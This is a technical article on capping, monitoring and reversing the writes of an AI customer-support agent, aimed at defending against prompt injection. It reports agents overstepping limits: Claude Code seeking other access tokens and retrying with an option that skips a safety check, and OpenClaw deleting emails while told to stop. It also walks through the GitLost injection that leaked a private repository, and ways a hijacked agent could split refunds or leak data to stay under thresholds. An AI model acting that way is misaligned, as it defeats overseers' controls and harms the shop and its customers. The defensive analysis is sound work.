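A limit on each request or session has the same weakness as a limit on each agent. "Unbounded consumption", which covers applications that lack proper controls on the resources they use, rose from tenth place to sixth in OWASP's 2026 list of risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP attributes the rise to the resources and costs needed to tackle the problem.

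SC Media quotes OWASP's example of a long conversation in which the model rereads more text at each turn, so the cost per turn rises from about $0.001 for the first to about $0.50 for the hundredth. No single request exceeds its budget, but many sessions together can cost hundreds of dollars. If the cost rose linearly, one 100-turn session would cost about $25 and ten about $250. A cap on refunds doesn't limit this expense, so the shop also needs a spending cap on its account with the model's provider.

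### Choosing the number

The shop can choose its cap from past refunds. A cap of 60, its record for one day, would never have blocked a customer, but it would on the first busier day. A cap of 75 leaves some room for growth. The shop should first check its busiest days by hand, because one of them may have been busy because of an unnoticed attack. If the shop expects more refunds in December, a manager can raise the cap for that month.

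The shop should test a token bucket by running the times and amounts of old refunds through it and counting how many it would have delayed or refused. Daily totals are not enough for this test, because a token bucket can block a burst on a quiet day. Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, used the same method to test a program that slows a computer's connections to new machines so that a worm cannot spread quickly. They ran recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's internal network through a simulation of the throttle. In their preliminary results, most of the traffic passed without delay, and the simulator classified no legitimate traffic as a worm.

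A lower cap reduces the possible loss but sends more legitimate work to staff. Suppose total refunds exceed $600 on 20 days a year, and an average of five refunds on each of those days fall over that limit. Lowering the daily cap from $1,000 to $600 would send those 100 refunds a year to staff. At ten minutes each and $20 an hour, handling them would cost about $333 a year. The lower cap would also reduce the worst loss from a two-day attack by $800. It would save money if the shop expected such an attack more than once every two and a half years, not counting the annoyance to customers who have to wait.

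A tight cap can prevent useful work. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 24 legitimate tasks and limited what it could spend on model calls. The agent completed 13 tasks with a fixed cap of $0.10, and 22 when the software extended the budget on evidence of progress.

The shop can't safely apply this method to refunds by counting each completed refund as progress, because a loop caused by prompt injection also completes refunds. Evidence of progress has to come from outside the agent. For example, when the agent reaches its cap, an employee could review the day's refunds before allowing another 20.

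### Why a limit per run is not a daily cap

GitHub's workflows limit how many writes of each type an agent can make in one run. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes further limits, including one on how often a single user can start a workflow. Its example allows each user five runs in 60 minutes, so if each run can post one comment, one account can cause 120 comments a day. The strictest setting, one run every three hours, still allows eight comments a day per account, or 400 a day for an attacker with 50 accounts.

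By default, the limit does not apply to users with the admin, maintain or write role. This spares trusted developers some inconvenience, but it also lets an attacker who steals one of their accounts start as many runs as other limits allow. Developers can remove the exemption.

GitHub's other controls each restrict something different:

| Control | Setting | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delay between actions | 10 seconds between agent assignments, 5 seconds between workflow dispatches | The total for the day |
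| Agent timeout | 20 minutes by default | How many runs take place |
| Concurrency | One agent job at a time for each AI engine | How many runs follow one another |
| Stop-after | A chosen date or period, such as 48 hours | Everything before the deadline |
| Manual review | An employee approves selected operations | Operations without a review, and careless approvals |

Developers cannot turn off the delays, which prevent bursts, but a ten-second delay would still allow 8,640 assignments a day. None of these controls totals the writes from all of a day's runs, so a developer who wants a daily cap has to keep a separate count that every job that writes checks and updates.

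### Loops that start more runs

An injected loop can become expensive within a few runs. Forcepoint, a security company, simulated a research assistant that read a poisoned source, which answered each lookup with more "related topics" to investigate. According to SC Media, an agent with no limit on its calls or on how deep it could follow the topics made 500 tool calls, at a simulated cost of $10. A second agent had a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker that stopped the run when it detected too many branching tasks. It made one call, for $0.02.

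Much of this large difference comes from the researchers' choices. They set the 500-call maximum and the price of $0.02 per call for the demonstration, and they used a simulated lookup instead of a live website. Because the second agent had all three controls, the result does not show which one stopped it. A research assistant that makes only one lookup is of little use, so developers can't use the simulation to estimate how much legitimate work the controls would block. Forcepoint had not seen this attack in the real world. The simulation counted tool calls, which may only read data, so its figures can't predict losses from writes.

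A loop can also continue across runs. GitHub prevents the most obvious case by ignoring events from its own bot account, so a comment that one run posts does not trigger another. But some writes are meant to start more work, such as assigning an issue to an agent or dispatching a workflow. GitHub allows only one of each per run by default, and warns that without limits one workflow could start three agents, each of which starts three more.

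If every run starts three others, the first run leads to 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 more over five generations. Even if each of them may post only one comment, together they can post 363. Limiting each run to starting one other replaces exponential growth with what GitHub calls "linear progression", but the chain still never ends by itself. At one minute per run, it would make 1,440 runs a day until someone stopped it.

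A chain of runs ends by itself only when a run doesn't start another. If each run had a 90% chance of starting one more, a chain would last ten runs on average. An attacker would write the injection to bring that chance as close to 100% as possible, so the shop needs a limit on the whole chain.

Every new run can share the budget of the run that started it. *Agent libOS* charges each operation to the process that performs it and to all the processes above it. If the first run may make ten writes and each new run gets ten of its own, the five generations can make 3,640 writes in total, counting the first run's. With a shared budget, they can make only ten. The executor has to record which run started which, because a hijacked agent could claim to be the first in its chain. It can also set a maximum depth, so that the agents a run starts cannot start others.

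Khan collected 110 reports and requests about budgets from the public bug trackers of agent frameworks, 63 of them confirmed cases of overspending. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 entries, and delegation to several agents accounts for 11. Khan searched for such problems, so the collection cannot show how common they are. Two people who sorted the entries agreed only moderately on the groups, and the money was spent on model calls, not writes. Still, the cases come from 21 projects, so the problem is not limited to one framework.

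A shared budget fails when the executor does not link a run to the one that caused it. Suppose the agent could send replies, and a supplier's agent answered each one. Every answer would open a new ticket and start a run that the executor treated as unrelated, with a new budget. The organisation's daily cap would still apply, because it counts writes from all runs.

### Text that spreads between agents

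Injected text can also tell an agent to copy it into places where other agents will read it. An agent that obeys is infected, in the sense that its own writes can now hijack others. The shop can roughly estimate how many agents each infected one will infect:

```text
new infections = writes per day x days active
                 x readers per write x success rate
```

At a hypothetical company, agents post comments on shared project pages. An infected agent posts 20 comments a day for two days before someone stops it. Three other agents read each comment, and each reading has a 2% chance of infecting the reader. The infected agent therefore causes an estimated 20 × 2 × 3 × 0.02 = 2.4 new infections, so the outbreak grows with each generation.

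Reducing the cap to five comments a day lowers the estimate to 0.6, so the outbreak shrinks and reaches an average of 2.5 agents, including the first. Keeping the original cap of 20 but stopping each infected agent after half a day also gives 0.6.

The success rate is the hardest part to estimate. Text that has already hijacked one agent is likely to work on others that use the same model, so a 2% rate from a benchmark may be far too low. At 50%, a cap of five comments a day would still allow 15 new infections. The formula can also overestimate the spread, because the same three agents might read every comment and no agent can become infected twice. The formula is most useful for comparing limits.

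On the support desk, almost no agents read what the support agent writes, because later runs do not receive its notes and its drafts go to employees. A customer might use an agent to read the shop's replies, but an employee would have to send the infected draft first.

Computer worms posed a similar problem two decades ago. In *Throttling Viruses*, Williamson observed that they spread far faster than people could respond. An infected computer contacts as many different machines as it can, while an uninfected one mostly contacts machines it has contacted recently. He therefore proposed limiting how quickly a computer could contact new machines.

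Twycross and Williamson's version of the throttle let a computer connect freely to five recently used addresses. It put any other connection in a queue and released connections to one new address each second. Because the throttle held connections in a queue, a mistake delayed an honest user by only a second or so. If the queue reached 100, the throttle blocked all further connections. They chose 100 because ordinary users rarely had more than a handful of connections in the queue.

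The throttle stopped the Nimda worm in a quarter of a second, after letting one connection through. A slower test worm, which attempted 20 connections a second, took 5.4 seconds to stop and made five connections. The researchers then released Nimda on a network of 16 computers. Without throttles, it infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. Throttling a quarter or half of the computers made little difference. With throttles on three-quarters of them, the worm reached about half the network in the same time, and with throttles on all of them it did not spread at all. Limits on only some of the agents that share a company's pages are likewise unlikely to help much.

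Williamson later designed a similar throttle for email viruses, which send messages to different addresses much faster than people do. This is a closer precedent for agents that write messages. An executor could let an agent keep writing to people it already deals with, delay messages to new recipients, and treat a long queue as a sign of a loop.

Such a throttle works against fast attacks. A worm that contacted one new machine a second would never build up a queue, but it could still reach 86,400 machines in a day. An injected agent can also write to new recipients slowly enough to avoid the throttle, so the executor needs a daily cap on new recipients as well as a rate limit.

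## Stopping the agent and undoing its writes

When the next write would exceed a cap, the executor can refuse that write, refuse the whole batch, queue it for an employee, or suspend the agent. The choice depends mostly on whether ordinary demand could explain so many writes:

| Response | When it is right | On the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one write | The agent's other writes make sense without it | A 251st tag in one day |
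| Refuse the batch | A half-finished batch would do harm, or no honest run would ask for so much | Three refunds requested on one ticket |
| Queue for an employee | Ordinary demand could explain it, and customers can wait | Refunds beyond $1,000 in the week before Christmas |
| Suspend the agent | Ordinary demand cannot explain it | Refunds beyond $1,000 on a quiet Tuesday |

Refunds on the shop's busiest day came to about $720, so outside the holiday season the executor should suspend the agent when a day's refunds reach $1,000. A needless suspension would cost only about $133, since staff would have to handle an average day's 40 refunds themselves, at ten minutes each and $20 an hour.

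### Errors that set off more attempts

As with Progent's error messages, a refusal that the agent can read may prompt it to try another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents do this by design after a person denies them permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two cases involving the company's own coding agent, neither with an attacker. In one, the agent searched configuration files for other access tokens after an authentication error. In the other, a deployment failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

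On the support desk, an error such as "refunds may not exceed $25" could lead a hijacked agent to split a $60 refund into three smaller ones. The executor should give detailed errors only for harmless mistakes, such as a missing field. When the agent reaches a limit, the executor should reply that an employee will handle the request, and record the reason where only staff can see it.

The executor should also count refusals. Claude Code stops the model after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session and asks the user what to do, or ends the run if no user is present. The shop's executor should add up refusals across runs too, in case an attacker spreads the attempts over many tickets.

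*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report. A financial company's agent found a corrupted value in a ledger, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to fix the record, and in under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions. At roughly $3.33 a call, a limit of 200 calls an hour would have kept the bill under $700. A cap on database writes alone might have saved very little, because the company was paying for calls.

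### Approval as the way past a cap

Queuing excess writes for an employee helps only if the employee reads them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic's research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

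Anthropic published these results to promote the automated reviewer. The testers were also not working on their own code, and employees who are may be more careful. But the problem is older than agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 and 2012 in which few people paid attention to permission screens and many accepted consent dialogs that looked familiar. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

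Asking people to set rules in advance may not help either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each type of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. The agent carried out 148 excessive actions in that group, 133 of which the participants had personally approved. The group blocked fewer excessive actions than the people who had to approve or reject every action.

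People may review rare, larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of single requests, though plans also give people more to disagree with. The shop should therefore show an employee one list of queued refunds instead of 20 separate prompts. The list should come from the shop's records and show the order, amount and customer's refund history for each refund. It should leave out the agent's explanation, which an attacker may have influenced. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from its automated reviewer for a similar reason.

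The shop should add the full $500 to its worst-case loss for an approval that releases another 20 refunds. If all 20 were fraudulent and the employee caught them at the testers' rate, about 17 would still go through.

### Warnings and the time to suspension

A warning below the cap gives staff a chance to act before the agent reaches it. The shop could set one at $750 in 24 hours, just above its record, and another at ten refunds in an hour. If the 60 refunds on the busiest day were spread evenly over 12 hours, that was five an hour, so ten would be unusual. But real requests come in bunches, so the shop should check both figures against past refunds.

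The warning should go to someone who can suspend the agent, and then to a second person if the first doesn't respond within 15 minutes. It must not go to the support inbox, where the agent would treat it as another ticket.

How much a quick response saves depends on the type of limit. The table shows the most an attack could take before suspension, with a $1,000 cap on refunds in any 24 hours:

| Time from first bad refund to suspension | Sliding window, 75 in 24 hours | Bucket of 10, refilled at 65 a day |
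|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $1,000 | $250 |
| 3 hours | $1,000 | $450 |
| 8 hours | $1,000 | $775 |
| 2 days | $2,000 | $2,000 |

With the sliding window, an attacker can take the whole $1,000 before anyone reads the warning. The executor can prevent this by automatically suspending the agent at the tenth refund in an hour, which limits a fast attack to $250 under either method. An attacker who made nine refunds an hour would avoid that trigger but reach the $750 warning in a little over three hours.

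Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance from specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The guidance also favours automatic suspension, and it proposes measuring exposure in minutes because agents act much faster than people. It advises companies to collect at least 30 days of data on normal behaviour before tuning their detection rules. A new agent needs fixed caps during that period, because the shop does not yet know what an unusual day looks like.

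### Suspending the agent in the right order

Telling an agent to stop does not reliably suspend it. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete or archive and to wait for her approval. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that it trashed and archived hundreds of emails instead, and carried on while she sent messages from her phone telling it to stop. She had to run to her computer and kill the processes. Yue, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, said her inbox was so large that the software compressed the agent's context and lost the instruction to wait.

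A daily cap of 20 deleted or archived emails, enforced outside the model, would have stopped the agent even without that instruction. It would also have made a legitimate clean-up of a large inbox very slow unless Yue approved further batches.

The shop should suspend its agent in this order:

1. **Revoke the write credential.** The shop disables the executor's payment and help-desk keys with the companies that issued them. This also stops any forgotten script that uses the same keys. Staff need separate keys so that they can continue to issue refunds by hand.
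2. **Stop the running sessions.** Staff kill the agent's processes and prevent new emails from starting more runs.
3. **Drain the queue.** Staff put every waiting write on hold so that no program sends it later. Otherwise, the executor would resend pending refunds as soon as it had a new key. Staff also look up each pending refund with the provider, because some may have gone through just before the key stopped working.
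4. **Investigate.** Staff copy the logs, find the text that caused the writes and search other tickets for it before they restart the agent.

If staff stopped the sessions first, the executor could keep paying refunds from its queue while they looked for the right key. The guidance that Help Net Security describes is to take several steps at once: revoke credentials, suspend sessions, block outgoing traffic, disable tools, freeze the agent's state and restrict its data. The shop can write a script for this but should keep the manual steps in case the script fails.

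### Finding the agent's writes and separating them from other people's

To repair the damage, the shop first needs a complete list of what the agent wrote. Labels and logs like those of Cloudflare's WriteGuard identify the changes an agent made under an employee's name. The executor should also record which run made each write and which email that run had read, so that staff can start from a hostile email and find every write that may have resulted from it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends linking outside effects to the records behind them in this way. Of the 435 works it surveyed, only 27 offered any way to roll back an agent's changes.

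Restoring last night's backup would remove the agent's writes, but also everything staff had changed since. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested this with text files that an agent had edited and someone else had then changed. Restoring the whole file erased the later work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

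For database records, Waghmare and Sufi used a conditional update, much like the one that protects a store-credit balance during a retry. The shop could restore a ticket's old tag in the same way:

```sql
UPDATE tickets
SET    tag = 'late'
WHERE  ticket_id = 7310
  AND  last_write_id = 'agent-90211';
```

If an employee has edited the ticket since then, the last write has a different identifier and the command changes nothing. An employee then decides which tag is right. These tests made one change at a time, so they did not cover edits made to a record during the repair.

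### Compensating actions and sagas

Staff cannot restore an old value when a write has taken effect in another company's system. They need a compensating action, a new write that offsets the earlier one, such as cancelling a booking. A saga is a sequence of steps, each with a compensating action prepared in advance. Suppose the shop's software sends a replacement mug by reserving one from stock, buying a shipping label and booking a courier. If the courier booking fails, the software requests a refund for the label and then releases the reserved mug. It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones.

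Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed sagas for databases in 1987, and researchers have recently adapted them to agents. *SagaLLM* (2025) saves each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning, and uses them to work out how to reverse it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, by Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), relies less on the model. Its software logs every tool call, and when a step fails it retries, looks for an alternative, and finally runs the reversals in the right order. Developers can specify each tool's reversal, although a language model chose the reversals in most of the tests.

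On retail tasks from a customer-service benchmark, RAC succeeded in 100% of cases, compared with 98% for SagaLLM and 90% for an ordinary agent. In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking was set to fail, so it had to cancel the first two. RAC managed this in two of three attempts, SagaLLM in one and the ordinary agent in none. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, every system failed all three attempts. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems. Perera and colleagues also had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it.

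In another test, run without the usual limits, SagaLLM made about 34,000 unnecessary reversals before it gave up, so the shop's repair program needs its own cap and idempotency keys. If the program has no reversal for a write, it should pass that write to staff. RAC instead treats such a write as having had no side effects.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to keep the agent out of the repair. Two small open models normally completed 83.5% of tasks. When a write succeeded but the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Simple retries duplicated the write in 53.3% of trials. Adding idempotency keys reduced this only to 45.4%, mainly because few of the destinations supported them. Larger commercial models showed the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

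Sagas usually start reversing when a step fails, but an injected refund succeeds, so nothing triggers the reversal. Staff have to start it, using the list of the suspended agent's writes. *Agent libOS* treats a reversal as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation. The support agent should not have that authorisation, since an injected prompt could then make it undo genuine work. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that if several agents have changed the same records, reversing one agent's writes may require coordination with the others.

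### Writes that nobody can reverse

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes according to how far someone can undo them. The examples here come from the shop:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Looking up an order |
| R1, restorable | The software can write back the saved old state, and no outsider saw the change | Changing a tag |
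| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Booking a courier who charges to cancel |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Refunding $25 |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Emailing one customer's address to another |

A second email can apologise for the first, but the recipient has already read it. Deleting published data does not remove the copies people have made. A refund may become irreversible in practice once the customer has withdrawn the money and stopped answering. The classes don't measure the size of the harm, so Waghmare and Sufi's default policy would require a person to approve every R3 action, including a $25 refund. The shop can reasonably make an exception for such refunds because its cap keeps the loss affordable.

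The best protection for an irreversible write is to delay it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent make reversible writes immediately but holds its emails until the whole task is ready to finish. In one test, it sent all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones, although this depends on someone having classified each tool correctly. In a separate test where 30% of tool calls failed, Atomix completed 57% of tasks cleanly, compared with 0–7% for most alternatives. Restoring a saved state and replaying the steps did about as well, at 53%, but it cannot undo a sent email.

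*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also holds outside writes in an outbox, then checks the whole task before releasing them. This can catch harmful combinations of calls, such as reading a secret and then posting a summary of it. In the paper's test, Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows before any harmful write took effect, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14.

The shop could hold each refund for two hours before sending it to the payment provider. If the executor counted held refunds towards its caps and warnings, and suspended the agent within two hours of the first bad request, staff could cancel all the fraudulent refunds before any money left the shop. Few customers would mind the delay, since card refunds often take days to arrive. The delay gives no protection against an attack slow enough to escape notice, because each refund still goes out after two hours.

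## Harm that fits within the limits

A single write can pass every check and still do serious harm. If an employee sends a draft that contains another customer's home address, no limit has failed, because the shop allows drafts and this one was within the daily cap of 250.

Caps work best when each write does little harm, but a leak can be severe even if the text is short. A password might be only 16 characters long. A reply of 5,000 characters could hold the names and addresses of 50 customers, at 100 characters each. Lowering the cap from 250 drafts to one would still allow either leak.

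### How one permitted comment exposed a private repository

On July 6, 2026, the security company Noma Security disclosed GitLost, an attack of this kind on GitHub Agentic Workflows. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the workflow Noma tested started when someone assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and body and replied in a comment. It could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones. Noma's issue, in a public repository, looked like a routine request from a sales executive. The agent fetched the README (a project's introductory file) from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment.

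MCP Directory's *GitLost* reproduces the workflow file, which requested only read permissions and allowed only one type of write, a comment. The agent reached the private repository through a separate read-only token with a wider scope. One guard controlled which repositories the agent could read and another controlled which writes it could make, but neither checked whether a permitted comment contained text from a private repository.

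GitHub's guardrails did not prevent the leak either. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the guardrails blocked the harmful request on its own, but a small change in wording made it look like part of an existing task.

In SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, Sasi Levi, Noma's research lead, says the leak happened because the agent could read private repositories while taking in text from a public one, and had a built-in way to publish. Noma advised companies to give agents the minimum permissions, restrict what they can post publicly, and keep users' text separate from the agent's instructions.

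According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub knew that Noma planned to publish but did not answer questions from The Register, a technology news site. Noma had proposed a note in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it by then. Forkast reports that GitHub later updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration, but issued no security advisory or public statement. GitHub (2026) had emphasised the layered safeguards in Agentic Workflows when it announced the public preview on June 11.

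Several developers denied that GitLost was a vulnerability in GitHub, because the researchers had created the broad token themselves. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that a workflow cannot read other repositories unless a developer supplies a token with access to them. MCP Directory replies that a demonstration has to set up the conditions it is meant to demonstrate. Noma used its own repositories, and the leaked file held only a few words, so the test shows what this configuration allows but not how many organisations use it. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a similar earlier attack, in which a malicious public issue made an agent reveal private information through GitHub's MCP server.

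The October 1, 2026 version of GitHub's safe outputs specification treats the exposure of private data in public places as a separate threat. By default, GitHub's gateway restricts what private workflows can write to public destinations. Developers can opt out, but in strict mode the compiler, which turns a workflow file into a GitHub Actions job, rejects every opt-out. Outside strict mode, it only issues a warning. In July, strict mode still accepted exemptions for named servers, according to GitHub's *feat* (2026), the record of a code change merged six days after Noma's disclosure.

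It is unclear whether the specification's default covers GitLost, because it applies to "private workflows" and Noma's workflow ran in a public repository. A guard mentioned in the July change appears to cover this case by limiting the agent to public repositories. Developers can avoid relying on either guard by giving the workflow a narrower token. *GitHub Removes PAT Requirement for Agentic Workflows* describes one that lasts for a single run and has only the permissions set in the workflow file.

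### Limiting reads and destinations together

A cap on the number of writes cannot limit the harm of disclosure, so the shop must limit what the agent reads and where its text can go. An agent cannot publish private data if it never reads any or if its text stays inside the company. Some agents need to both read private data and write to the public, and for them the executor needs a rule that decides where their text can go based on what they have read.

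GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains a long-studied method called decentralised information flow control. Every agent and every piece of data carries a set of tags. Secrecy tags show where data came from, and a small program compares the sets before each read or write:

```text
read allowed only if
  resource's secrecy tags are a subset of the agent's

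write allowed only if
  agent's secrecy tags are a subset of the resource's
```

To read a private repository, an agent must carry that repository's tag. A public comment carries no secrecy tags, so an agent with the tag cannot write one. The program does not have to understand the comment, so rewording or translating the private text would not get around the rule. But the rule also blocks harmless comments from the same agent. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, wrote that its system tracked secrecy tags but did not yet enforce them, so it could not prevent leaks between repositories. The default block in the October specification partly addresses this problem.

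On the support desk, each customer's records and any drafts addressed to that customer would carry the customer's tag. If someone complained about a gift, the agent might need the records of both the buyer and the recipient. After reading both, it would carry both tags and could write to neither customer, so an employee would have to answer.

### Misuse that stays below the threshold

An attacker who guesses the limits can stay under all of them. The shop's genuine refunds average $480 a day, which leaves $270 before the $750 warning. Ten fraudulent refunds of $25 fit into that gap, and if the attacker spreads them over the day, they also stay below ten refunds in an hour. At ten a day, they would cost the shop $7,500 over 30 days, while a two-day attack that reached the cap would cost $2,000. The worst-case formula still holds, but it takes many more days for someone to stop the agent.

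Limits over longer periods catch some of this. Genuine refunds average $3,360 a week. If the shop set a warning at $4,200 in refunds over any seven days, ten fraudulent refunds a day would trigger it on the fourth day of an otherwise average week. An attacker who took only $100 a day would stay below it.

Random checks can catch even smaller thefts. Suppose an employee checks five refunds a day against the order and the courier's records, and can recognise a fraudulent one. If ten of a day's 50 refunds are fraudulent, the employee has a 69% chance of picking at least one. If only two of 42 are, the chance is 23% a day but 92% over ten days, by which time the attacker has taken $500. At ten minutes each, the checks cost about $17 a day. The executor should choose which refunds to check, because a hijacked agent would choose genuine ones.

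Private information can also leak slowly. If an agent may pick one of four public labels for each issue, every choice can reveal 2 bits. A random password of 16 letters and digits contains about 95 bits, so 48 labels could reveal all of it. A scan for leaked passwords would find nothing, since each label is an ordinary word. The secrecy rule would prevent this leak, because it would block the agent from writing to a public issue after reading the password.

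#### Dividing the work

With a limit of two refunds per customer each month, ten fraudulent refunds a day would require 150 customer accounts. The organisation's cap applies to their combined refunds, but the total stays below it. Staff can look for links between the accounts, such as a shared payment card or delivery address.

An attacker can also spread the fraud across many companies. If 200 shops use the same support software and each loses $50 a day, the attacker takes $10,000 a day and no single shop sees anything unusual. Only a company that serves many of the shops, such as the software vendor or a payment provider, is likely to notice, so shops should report even small frauds to these companies.

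Dividing work among agents can hide a disclosure. Suppose one agent summarises private records for internal use, and another uses the summaries to answer questions from the public. Private information can reach the public this way while both agents stay within their limits, because the first never publishes anything and the second never opens a private record. Secrecy tags solve this only if they stay attached to the summaries. GitHub Next hopes to extend its tags to services such as Slack and Jira, a system for tracking work, but each service needs its own program to label the data, and text loses its tags when it passes through a service without one.

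### Using up the cap on purpose

An attacker may use up a cap deliberately to block legitimate requests. If a rival's customers or a hijacked agent uses up the day's refunds, genuine customers have to wait. The attacker may not need an injection. With a cap of 250 tags a day, anyone could send 250 ordinary-looking emails before a customer reports that a battery caught fire. The agent would tag those emails correctly and then be unable to tag the fire report as urgent.

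The simplest protection is to make refused work visible. The help desk can show untagged tickets at the top of the queue so that employees see them first. Urgent safety reports should also have a separate allowance that other tags cannot use up.

The executor can reserve part of the refund cap, such as $700 of the daily $1,000, for customers who placed their first order more than 90 days ago. New accounts could then exhaust only the remaining $300, which takes 12 refunds of $25. Such an attack would block refunds for genuine new customers until the cap reset, but the shop could still refund most other customers. A patient attacker could get around the reserve by letting accounts age before using them.

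Size limits can cause the same problem. GitHub's workflows can store an agent's notes in a comment and load them for later runs. The specification limits these notes to 16 KiB per file and 48 KiB in total. If they exceed either limit, the next run receives none of them. A hijacked run that managed to store too much text could therefore leave later runs without notes they need.

An attacker could also exhaust the daily cap repeatedly to get it raised, since a manager who has to deal with a suspended agent every morning may want to end the disruption. Before raising the cap, the manager should check a sample of the writes that used it up.

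### False writes that pass every check

The executor can check that "damaged" is a permitted reason for a refund, but it can't check whether the mug arrived broken. GitHub's specification recommends monitoring, anomaly detection and periodic review for the same weakness in its own workflows.

Some false claims conflict with other records. The executor can check the courier's system for when the parcel arrived before accepting "missing" or "late" as a reason. A dishonest customer would then tend to choose "damaged", which courier records can't disprove. The shop could require a photograph for larger claims and watch whether "damaged" suddenly accounts for more of its refunds.

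False text is harder to check. A hijacked agent might write in an internal note that a customer has proved their identity, and an employee might then change the account's email address because of it. The label on the note shows that an agent wrote it, but not whether the claim is true. Facts that lead to further action should have their own fields, which only the executor or an employee can fill in. Employees can then treat everything in a note as a claim to check.

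In July 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced a public preview in which an agent gives a reason and a confidence level for its changes to an issue. Maintainers can hold some changes for approval, such as closing an issue or assigning it to someone. This helps with ordinary mistakes, because the reason often shows a maintainer where the agent went wrong. It helps much less against an injection, because the hijacked agent also supplies the reason and the confidence level. Whether a change is held should depend on its type and target, so that the agent cannot avoid review by claiming higher confidence.

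### Stored text that misleads a later run

Stored text can mislead a later run even if it contains no instruction. In an example from GitHub's specification, a run with the lowest trust level writes fabricated results to a shared file, and a more trusted run then reads the file and acts on them. A filter that looks for instructions could let such text through.

GitHub prevents this case by separating memory by trust level. It also discards stored memory when a developer changes the rules about whose content an agent may read. On a support desk, though, every run reads strangers' emails, so all runs would have the same low trust level and could still poison one another. The shop avoids this by withholding the agent's notes from later runs.

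Even so, the agent can end up reading some of its own text again. If an employee sends a draft and the customer replies, the reply usually quotes the draft, and the agent reads it as part of the email on its next run. Outsiders can also write to the shop's records directly, for example in an order's delivery instructions. The executor should treat these fields as untrusted text even though they come from the shop's own database, and leave out any that the agent does not need.

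If the agent needs a memory, the executor can store a few fixed facts for each ticket, such as "refund issued" and its date. It should take these facts from its own records and delete them when staff close the ticket. An attacker would then be unable to plant free text in the memory, though the agent would lose the nuances of a long complaint.

### Filtering what the agent reads

GitHub's integrity filtering tackles the problem earlier by removing untrusted content before it reaches the agent. It judges each item by its author's relationship to the repository and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it. It does not examine the wording, so an attacker cannot get past it by rephrasing. GitHub Next gives five levels:

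| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests, and code on the main branch |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Content from anonymous users and users with no history |
| Blocked | Content from users the maintainers have blocked |

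The developer sets a minimum level, and the filter removes anything below it from what the agent reads. GitHub Next suggests "merged" for an agent that reviews code and "approved" for one that updates documentation. According to GitHub, the default is "approved" for public repositories and "none" for private ones.

The default for public repositories should hide a stranger's issue from the agent. Noma worked in its own repositories and assigned the issue itself, so GitLost does not show whether the same request from a real stranger would have reached the agent. But an agent that sorts new issues has to read what outsiders write, so GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, lowers the filter's minimum to "unapproved". The filter therefore gives the least protection to agents whose job is to deal with the public.

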